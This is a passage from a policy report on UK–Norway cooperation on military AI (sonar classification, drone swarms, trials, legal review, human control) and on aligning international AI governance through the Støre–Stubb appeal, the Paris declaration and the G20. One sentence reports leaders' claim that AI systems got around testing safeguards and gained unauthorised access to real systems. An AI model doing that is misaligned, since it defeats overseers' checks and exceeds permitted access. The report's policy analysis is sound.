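| Mine hunting | The navies plan motherships for uncrewed systems | A shared AI system to steer the vehicles or recognise mines |
| Sorting sonar data | FFI works on AI for surveillance data in general | A shared system that flags possible submarines |
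| Maintenance | The navies plan to share facilities | AI that predicts when a frigate part will fail |

High North News' *Norway to Invest in Defense-Oriented Science and Innovation in the North* reported that the swarm in Finnmark took part in the exercise Nordic Response. The British company Arondite makes Cobalt, and it announced an Oslo office on the day the ministers signed their statement. It plans to invest 430 million kroner in Norway over five years, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Britisk forsvars-KI-selskap med storinvestering i Norge* (2026). The Commando Force uses Cobalt and often trains and operates with Norwegian forces, so Cobalt is probably the quickest way to get both countries' troops using the same AI software.

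Sonar would be slower but more valuable, because it is central to the frigates' purpose. Suppose undersea sensors pick up 10,000 contacts in a month, mostly whales, fishing boats and noise, and only five are submarines. An AI system that flags 90% of the submarines and wrongly flags 1% of everything else would raise about 104 alarms. That would save the operators a lot of listening, but only four or five of the alarms would be real. Operators who believed every alarm would send frigates to investigate about 100 false ones, and if they grew tired of false alarms, they might ignore a submarine.

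### From idea to use

RAID and the Norwegian centre would first have to agree on a specific need, such as halving the time operators spend checking contacts near a particular set of cables without missing more submarines than they do now. Both navies would have to want this enough to spare some experienced sonar operators for the trials.

The next problem is sharing data. Sonar recordings are secret partly because they reveal how well a navy's own sensors work. NATO's security rules give the two countries a basis for sharing recordings, but they would still have to agree on who can see which ones and whether a company may keep a model trained on them. Alternatively, each navy could train a model on its own recordings and share only the model. This reveals less, though an expert can sometimes extract information about the training data from the model. Export rules also apply. If the system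 contains American parts or software, Britain may need permission from the US government before giving it to Norway.

Testers would then take the system to the Arctic. Batteries run down faster there in low temperatures. Sound also travels differently through cold, layered water, and ice is noisy, so a model trained in the English Channel might do badly off Finnmark. The Norwegian government wants to open an FFI department in Tromsø and has proposed 20 million kroner for it (Brandt, 2026, *Gir 20 millioner til FFI-avdeling i nord*). The department could be a good base for joint trials.

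Testers will also need to run long trials, because a short trial is weak evidence of reliability. If a system completes ten independent runs without failing, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. After 60 runs without a failure, that upper limit falls to about 5%. The result applies only to conditions like those in the trial, so 60 runs in calm summer weather would not show much about how the system performs in winter.

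Lawyers should be involved from the beginning. Both countries have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires states to check whether a new weapon would break international law. A program that only sorts sonar contacts may not count as a weapon, but it would probably need a review if its output went straight to a torpedo system. Each country remains responsible for its own decision, although they could share the evidence. A retrained model may behave differently from the version the lawyers approved, and Knighton wants the forces to take up new models every six months or faster, according to City AM's *UK defence chief*. The two countries would therefore need to agree in advance which changes require a new review.

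They would also have to decide what a person must approve. For sonar, a sensible division would let the AI system rank contacts and alert the crew, while an operator decides whether a contact is a submarine and a commander decides separately whether to attack. The operator should be able to hear the original recording, because a score alone, such as 87%, gives them little basis for disagreeing with the system.

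Finally, both navies have to certify the system. If each repeats all the other's tests, the joint project could take longer than two national ones. The navies should agree before the trials what evidence they will both accept, and then run separate tests only where their equipment or rules differ. They also need to decide who can withdraw the system after an accident. If a Norwegian crew found a dangerous fault, British ships should not keep using the same version while officials discussed the fault.

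### Competing with Ukraine and the United States

President Volodymyr Zelenskyy and Prime Minister Andy Burnham signed a declaration on military AI in Kyiv on 24 August 2026. Like the Oslo statement, it is non-binding, but it is more specific than that statement's defence section. According to the text from the Prime Minister's Office, governments will work together on AI models, secure data and system checks, companies will build tools for agreed military problems, and universities will do research. The leaders want to start with work already under way, on a "pilot-first basis", and promised further arrangements "within the next few months".

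Ukraine also has data from a large war, which Norway cannot match. Army Technology reported that British researchers will get access to Avengers AI Labs, a database of observations from thousands of cameras and sensors on the battlefield. Britain and Ukraine are setting up a joint "AI cell" of engineers, academics, military specialists and businesses. Britain is also supporting the launch of A1, a Ukrainian defence AI centre that will analyse combat data and develop autonomous systems, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. Stanciuc (2026), in *The UK and Ukraine have signed a declaration on AI-enabled military capabilities*, found no indication of what funding was behind the declaration.

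Britain and the United States announced their own partnership on AI and autonomy in September 2026, after years of working together in the field. Under an earlier four-year agreement, their defence laboratories built a common platform for sharing data and algorithms, according to ITPro's *UK and US defence labs collaborate on mission-ready AI tech*. In April 2023 they held a trial with Australia at Upavon in southern England, where the three countries' drones and other systems worked as one swarm to find and track military targets, as Shephard Media's *UK plays host to inaugural AUKUS Pillar 2 AI and autonomy trial* reported. The teams retrained AI models during flight and exchanged them between countries. Britain and Norway would need to do something similar for a joint swarm, although conditions in Finnmark are very different from those at Upavon.

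RAID could probably support all three partnerships, but it could not lead three full programmes. If it divided its £100 million equally among its four problems, each would get £25 million, with nothing set aside for foreign partners. British commanders also have demands. Ukraine will usually have the stronger claim because its soldiers need results now. The United States has leverage because Healey and colleagues want its government's help in getting access to the most advanced American models.

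Norway's best chance is to offer Arctic conditions and a navy with nearly identical frigates, which the others can't. It could also benefit from the other partnerships, since Burnham and Zelenskyy agreed that they could share the results of their work with trusted allies if both countries consent. Norwegian officials could, for example, ask for tools that work despite jamming, test them in the north and send back the results. This would take less of RAID's time than starting from nothing. RAID should leave most of the underwater work to the Royal Navy and Dstl, because undersea warfare isn't one of its four starting problems.

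Healey and colleagues also promised to compare British programmes with those of allies and look for places to hold shared trials. If they have done this for Norway, the two countries may already have much of the list the ministers asked for, though they have not published one.

### Human control of weapons

Both countries support human control of weapons that use AI, but they disagree about how far international law should regulate such weapons. British policy requires human involvement suited to the circumstances when weapons can identify, select and attack targets, but it does not require a person to approve every shot. The UK published five ethical principles for military AI in 2022 and more detailed internal rules, known as JSP 936, in 2024, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). The ministry has also had an ethics advisory panel since 2021. In international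 talks, the British government has long argued that existing humanitarian law makes a new treaty unnecessary.

Norway is more open to new rules. In 2022 it joined France, Germany and other European countries in proposing that states give up weapons that operate completely outside human control and regulate other autonomous weapons. The overall aim of the Norwegian defence ministry's AI strategy, *Strategi for kunstig intelligens for forsvarssektoren*, is to use AI responsibly to support the country's security and defence goals. This aim is too general to determine what a crew may delegate to a machine.

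These positions are compatible for now, because neither government wants weapons without any human control. But if Norway joined a treaty that Britain rejected, a jointly developed weapon might be illegal for Norway's navy while remaining legal for Britain's, even on identical ships. The two countries could reduce this risk by building every joint system to the stricter rule, or at least by making sure that Norway can switch off the functions it isn't allowed to use.

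#### Objections and replies

Critics worry most about people trusting AI too much. In *KI i krig er allerede ille nok*, published in the Norwegian defence magazine Forsvarets forum, the student and author Ali (2026) uses the American strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 as a warning. Ali writes that the strike killed 158 people, including 120 children, after an AI system failed to detect that the intelligence was outdated and the people involved did not check it properly. She cites an internal investigation, which found the school listed as a military site. On her account, having people in the chain of decisions did not prevent the strike.

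Training can't make up for a lack of time, though people usually propose better training and oversight to prevent such mistakes. Hess (2026), in *Vi ønsker kritisk tenkning. Men tåler vi den?*, rightly argues that officers must be able to question information and understand the limits of AI systems. But if an AI system proposes 60 targets an hour and one officer has to approve them, the officer has a minute for each. A government could truthfully say that a human approved every strike, even though nobody had properly checked any of them.

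Military leaders answer that slowing down is dangerous too. Knighton said that if Britain can't keep up with the newest AI, "we'll lose". His argument is strongest for short-range defence. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers 20 km in just over a minute, and warships already carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically. The argument is much weaker for planned attacks on buildings, where commanders can normally take longer. For sonar and planning, the forces could get most of the benefit of AI without letting it decide whom to attack.

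Critics also object to the secrecy. Ali points out that Norway has long promised to work for international rules on autonomous weapons, but its army started using its first AI-controlled drone swarm in 2025. She wants the Norwegian arms industry to explain how it uses AI in weapons and where human control begins and ends. The British government has promised an expert advisory group, strict policies and "meaningful oversight" for RAID. However, it gave the taskforce its exemptions while the Ministry of Defence was still promising to develop a legal and ethical framework for AI. The government should publish which controls RAID can skip and confirm that legal reviews are not among them.

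### Signs of delivery

RAID and the Norwegian centre could show progress without revealing anything useful to Russia. They could start by naming one project, the military unit that wants it, the official in charge and the budget. A general promise to work on "autonomy in the High North" would add nothing to the Lunna House Agreement.

A joint trial would be better evidence. Britain has promised to include AI in all major exercises, and its marines already train in Norway, so the obvious place to start is an exercise that both forces have already planned. The two governments could publish the date, the general purpose and whether each force used the other's data or software, which would distinguish a joint trial from a British company's sales demonstration of its drones to Norwegian officers.

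A shared contract would be the strongest sign of joint development, because it would commit money and settle who owns the software and who pays for updates. Arondite's investment is not evidence of this, since the company made that decision itself. A Norwegian order for Cobalt would be stronger evidence if the two forces had agreed on common requirements and could use the system together. But even a contract would show only that the governments had bought something. RAID's stated measure of success is "operational advantage delivered, not technology demonstrated", which for the sonar project would mean British and Norwegian crews finding submarines sooner, or with fewer people, than they do now.

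## Bringing British and Norwegian positions on international AI rules closer

The British and Norwegian governments agreed on more about international AI rules in the French declaration they both signed in Paris on 9 November 2026 than in their ministers' joint statement in Oslo three days later. In the text published by the Cabinet Office, Narayan and Micaelsen promised a stronger dialogue to promote "more complementary and interoperable" AI governance, including for advanced AI. They also wanted British and Norwegian initiatives to reinforce each other in international organisations, standards work and capacity-building. They didn't name the initiatives, but each prime minister had launched one in September, and the obvious task for officials is to connect the two.

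### What interoperable rules are

Two countries' rules are interoperable when their laws differ but a company or agency can use the same evidence to show it complies with both. Data protection already works roughly this way between Norway and the UK.

The easiest thing for the two countries to share on AI is a vocabulary. Suppose an AI agent run by a software supplier deletes patients' appointments at hospitals in Bergen and Leeds. If Norway graded incidents by the number of people affected and the UK by cost, the same event could be rated serious in one country and minor in the other. The supplier would write two reports that would be hard to compare. A common form would need only about eight entries: the model and its version, the product built on it, the time, what happened, who was harmed, how badly, how the supplier stopped it, and whether the same fault could exist elsewhere. The last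 entry is probably the most useful to the other country, which may still have time to prevent the same damage.

Accepting each other's test results is harder, because a regulator has to trust the tester and understand the method. Mutual recognition, in which approval in one country counts as approval in the other, is harder still, because officials give up a decision they used to make.

Officials could start with a "crosswalk", a table that matches each requirement in one country to its nearest equivalent in the other. American and Singaporean officials published one for their voluntary AI frameworks in 2023. A British–Norwegian version would need no new law and would show companies which documents they can use in both countries.

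### The appeal from Støre and Stubb

Prime Minister Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched their appeal on 21 September 2026, at the start of the UN General Assembly's main week. They had agreed to lead it only a week earlier, at a dinner for European leaders in Rovaniemi in northern Finland, according to Digi.no's *Norge tar initiativ til internasjonal KI-kontroll* (2026). They spent that week telephoning other governments for support.

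The text, published in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is only about 250 words long. The leaders wrote that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They then made three demands:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who get enough access to judge the risks.
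- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluations.
- UN member states should build on existing arrangements and "explore creating an international institution". It would be able to set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI models cross capability thresholds.

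It is odd that the leaders addressed the word "mandatory" to companies, which can only bind themselves, and did not ask governments to pass laws that would bind everyone. They also left the thresholds undefined, which probably helped them collect signatures quickly but leaves the hard negotiation for later.

At the launch they had 22 leaders from 20 countries, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The others included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Sweden was the only Nordic country missing from that first list.

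The UK did not sign the appeal. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, France, Japan and India had not signed by the next day either. The appeal remains open to other leaders, but the UK does not appear to have signed since.

#### The comparison with nuclear inspection

Støre compared AI to nuclear technology, which can produce both electricity and a terrible weapon. He told Digi.no that this dual use is why the world has the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), with its safety routines and controls.

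The United States and the Soviet Union both backed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, in the middle of the Cold War, so rivals can agree on limits when both fear the alternative. Limits on AI would probably be harder to verify. IAEA inspectors use seals, cameras and samples to check a country's declared uranium and plutonium, which are hard to make, but a trained AI model is easy to copy. One with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take up two terabytes and fit on an ordinary hard drive. Inspectors could more easily watch the large data centres where companies train such models, but they would still have to find out what the chips were computing.

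The IAEA started work eleven years before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. States could likewise give an AI institution a small task, such as collecting incident reports, long before they agree on any limits.

#### Reactions and follow-up

Micaelsen, then new in his job, was asked on the radio what an appeal changes. According to *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026), he more or less conceded that it would not change much, but said Norway had little choice except to use every diplomatic and political means it has, because a few companies in a few countries lead the research. Norway has no large AI developer to regulate, so it can influence the most advanced models mainly through other governments.

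Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, responded to Støre and Stubb's appeal a week later. In *We must pressure AI companies* (2026), he called for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. The appeal does not propose such limits, although Støre has said that development must not go faster than people's ability to control it.

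The Norwegian government is using specialists' advice on its new AI strategy to follow up the appeal as well, Urke reported. Abroad, the clearest result so far is that the Paris declaration names the appeal among the efforts it builds on.

The appeal also fits Norway's earlier policy. In the *Joint Nordic Statement* (Permanent Mission of Iceland to the UN, 2025), the five Nordic countries asked for human oversight of AI and a unified approach to its governance at the UN. The idea of an institution that can verify what companies do goes further than that statement.

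### Burnham's plan for the G20

At the General Assembly the day after the appeal came out, Burnham offered the UK as an "honest broker" that could draw up global principles and standards for AI, and said he would use the British presidency of the G20 to get agreement on them. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*, he argued that the UK can bring a divided world together because it is America's closest ally, has deep ties with the EU, and works with China, India and Brazil. He also said elected governments should make the basic decisions about AI.

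Critics had attacked him for not backing the Norwegian–Finnish appeal. He answered from the podium that his G20 plan could incorporate other countries' initiatives, including Norway's. Five days later he met Støre in Liverpool, but the Prime Minister's Office's account of the meeting doesn't mention the appeal or a joint plan.

The British proposal became more specific in late November. Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of House of Commons committee chairs, that countries should rally behind the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He wants a "Manchester Compact" in 2027 that would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

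Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico report, lists five obstacles to the plan: American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from large technology companies, disagreements within the UK and a very tight timetable. It calls the plan a "coalition of the willing", which may be what Burnham ends up with if the whole G20 cannot agree.

### How much the two governments already agree on

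The French declaration, the Paris Call, is the best evidence of common ground. Burnham joined a call on AI chaired by President Emmanuel Macron on the day of the signing, according to *PM call with President Macron of France* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

Published lists of the signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries, including Norway but not the UK, and describes the list as open and still changing. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds the UK, Japan and Sierra Leone, so the UK probably signed late.

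| Subject | Norwegian–Finnish appeal | Paris declaration | Proposed Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Mandatory before release, with independent evaluators | A common evaluation framework, with independent evaluators where appropriate | Independent safety checks |
| Incidents | Shared reports of serious incidents | Common classification and timely sharing | Incident reporting |
| Human control | AI must stay under human direction | Developers must be able to shut their models down | Human intervention |
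| New institution | Explore one that can enable verification | Explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help | Not in EconoTimes' summary |

The two governments want much the same things from companies, but they seem to differ most on whether the world needs a new institution to check on those companies. This difference may explain why the UK signed in Paris but not in September. Burnham's office has not given a public reason, and he may have wanted to keep the United States open to a G20 deal. But the United States did not sign the Paris declaration either, so a wish to align with it cannot be the whole explanation. France and Japan made the same choices as the UK, which makes the institution a likely sticking point for all three.

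Officials can use the Paris text straight away. Its signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. If UK AISI and AI Norway test an open-weight model together, they could publish the results in that format as an example for other countries.

The declaration also has obvious weaknesses. It sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA says it lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

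### Two different legal systems

Norway takes its main AI law from the EU. The EU's AI Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" uses, such as recruitment and credit checks. It has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models. For the Act to apply in Norway, the EU and the EEA countries must add it to the EEA Agreement, and the Storting must give it effect in Norwegian law. Norway had no vote on the Act and can do little to change its content.

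The Norwegian government put a draft AI law out for consultation in June 2025 and aimed to have it in force by late summer 2026. In the EU, most of the high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, by up to 16 months for uses such as recruitment. Companies should therefore check with the Norwegian Communications Authority which duties apply on the day they sell.

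The UK has no general AI law. Its data protection, equality, medicines and financial regulators apply existing laws to AI, guided by five non-binding principles from 2023, including safety, fairness and transparency. The government wants an international agreement on safeguards before it introduces dedicated legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). However, it faces pressure in Parliament for stronger oversight at home. EconoTimes reported that the government also plans new cybersecurity reviews and legislation.

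Waiting lets the UK write a law that fits whatever the G20 agrees. But it weakens Burnham's negotiating position, because he is asking other countries to support incident reporting and independent checks that UK law does not yet require of AI developers in general. If the G20 talks fail, the UK will have lost a year or more.

The difference also limits what the dialogue with Norway can achieve. Parliament can move UK rules closer to Norway's at any time, but Norway can move towards British rules only where the AI Act allows it, for example in guidance, the sandbox and how it supervises companies.

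### Selling one AI system in Oslo and London

A British company with a tool that ranks job applications might want to sell the same version to a hospital in Oslo and a council in London. In the table, the AI Act's high-risk duties are assumed to apply in full in Norway.

| Stage | Oslo | London |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | Manage risks, check the training data, write a technical file, assess the tool against the Act, add the CE mark and register it | No approval specific to AI |
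| Local contact | A British company needs an authorised representative in the EEA | None needed |
| Personal data | The hospital assesses the privacy risks under the GDPR | The council does the same under the UK GDPR |
| Discrimination | Norway's Equality and Anti-Discrimination Act | The Equality Act 2010 |
| Human review | The company must design the tool so that people can oversee it | Applicants can ask for human review of important decisions made by software alone |
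| Serious faults | The company reports them to the authorities, normally within 15 days | No report specific to AI |

In both countries, the employer must also normally report a risky leak of personal data within 72 hours.

Mutual recognition would save the company little work here. Under the AI Act, the developer of a recruitment tool normally carries out the assessment itself, so there is no certificate from an outside body to recognise. The UK has no AI approval to recognise either.

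The company would save more if British buyers accepted the file it had already prepared for Norway. Suppose a London council's own questionnaire and tests take the company 120 hours. If the council accepted the Norwegian file and asked only about British law, which might take 30 hours, the company would save 90 hours, or 1,800 hours across twenty such councils. The British government could encourage this through its advice to public buyers, without a law or a treaty.

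The file would help only if both buyers understood the results in the same way. If the tool shortlists 10% of men and 7% of women, one buyer might see a gap of only three percentage points, while another might see that women are 30% less likely to be shortlisted. Both figures are correct, but a company could report whichever looked better. A shared reporting format should therefore require both, along with the number of applicants in the test.

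Mutual recognition would matter much more for products that need an outside assessment, such as AI in many medical devices. The UK already accepts medical devices with the European CE mark, so a company can often use its European approval there. Using a British approval in Norway is much harder, because the AI Act requires an agreement with the EU before Norway could accept a British assessment body's certificate. Narayan and Micaelsen can help prepare such an agreement but can't sign it.

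### Where to negotiate

| Forum | Norway's place | United States and China | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| G20 | Only as a guest | Both are members | Broad principles |
| G7 | Not a member | Only the United States | Common demands on developers |
| UN | Member | Both are members | A new institution |
| Standards bodies | Member | Both are in ISO, the global body | Test methods and technical files |
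| Network of AI institutes | Not a founding member | Only the United States | Comparable evaluations |

The G20 is the natural place for Burnham's principles, because the UK chairs it in 2027 and both AI superpowers are members. But it normally works by consensus, so Russia could block a text as easily as China or the United States. Norway is not a member, though Brazil invited it as a guest in 2024 and South Africa did in 2025. The UK could do the same, and should at least let Norwegian officials into the working meetings on AI. Otherwise, Burnham's promise to incorporate Norway's initiative would depend on British officials speaking for that initiative.

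Støre has not committed to a forum. He told Digi.no that the work could go through the UN or regional groups, and that agreement in the G7 would bring in the United States. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* (2026) reports that the heads of AI companies have already joined G7 leaders at the table in Évian. But the United States takes over the G7 chair from France in 2027, so Støre's best opportunity there may have passed.

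The UN has the strongest claim to represent all countries. Its members held their first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, and UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* describes its independent scientific panel on AI. The UN is the only realistic home for the institution Norway wants, especially if African and Asian countries are to trust it. But the UN is slow, and the UK, the United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution.

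Standards bodies get much less attention from politicians, but they would probably do the most to help a company selling in both Oslo and London. The Norwegian and British national standards bodies both belong to CEN and CENELEC, the European organisations that write technical standards to support the AI Act, and the British body remained a member after Brexit. A company that follows a standard the EU has formally adopted to support the Act is presumed to meet the corresponding part of it. If British buyers asked for the same standard, one set of documents would serve both markets. The drawback is that large companies can afford to send more experts to the committees than small companies or charities can.

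For incident reports, the two governments could start from the common reporting framework published in 2025 by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries to which both belong. Writing a new one would only add another format.

Britain and Norway could sensibly take the principles to the G20, the technical details to the standards bodies and the idea of an institution to the UN. But each government might treat its prime minister's initiative as a brand to protect. Officials could then spend 2027 promoting two similar lists of principles, which would give other governments an excuse to wait and see which one prevails.

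### What they can do without the United States and China

Critics can reasonably say that none of this matters unless the two countries with the most advanced AI take part. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that the UK can lead on preventing loss of control over AI but needs both of them to join. Støre also admits that a lot depends on what the two countries do.

Events this autumn mostly support the critics. Donald Trump promoted "super intelligence" at the UN while other leaders asked for safeguards, according to Euronews' *Leaders push for AI safeguards as Trump touts 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *'Rise to this moment'* that Trump also rejects the kind of global rules Burnham wants. Neither superpower signed the September appeal or the Paris declaration.

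The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, did take part in the Paris talks, although his government did not sign. More importantly, several American developers signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. They promised to disclose known risks, support independent evaluation where appropriate and build in ways to shut their models down. Google and Meta did not sign, and no court can enforce the promises. Still, British and Norwegian officials can ask the companies that signed for incident reports without waiting for the US government.

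Going by the signatory lists from the appeal's launch and the Dutch government, eight of the G20's 19 member countries have signed at least one of the two texts: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Africa, Türkiye and the UK. In the G7, only Italy and the United States signed neither. That is enough support for a common incident format among willing countries, but far short of a G20 consensus.

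The missing signatures matter more for some goals than for others. No group without the United States and China could enforce a limit on how capable AI models may become, because companies in those two countries could keep building more capable ones. But a shared incident form becomes useful as soon as two countries adopt it, and more useful with each country that joins. The UK and Norway should therefore start with the form and keep the thresholds for a wider negotiation. They should write the form so that American and Chinese officials could adopt it later without endorsing the rest of the appeal.

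### Signs of progress

A joint British–Norwegian paper for the G20 would be the easiest sign to look for that the two positions are moving closer, preferably by the spring of 2027, while officials can still change the draft compact. The paper should make clear whether the UK supports exploring a new institution, the main point on which the two governments appear to differ. A British signature on the September appeal would settle this immediately. A guest seat for Norway would be welcome but would show only that the two governments get on well.

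A shared standard would be stronger evidence that the two countries' positions are moving closer, because companies would use it. The two governments could name one European standard for testing or documenting AI systems and recommend it to public buyers. Outsiders could then check whether buyers in Oslo and London ask for it in their tenders.

A common incident format would probably be the most valuable result, and officials could test it cheaply before a real emergency. They could ask a company to report an invented fault, such as the deletion of hospital appointments, and time how long the right people in both countries took to receive the report, understand it and warn their hospitals. If Norwegian officials had to ask their British counterparts what "serious" meant, the form would need revising.
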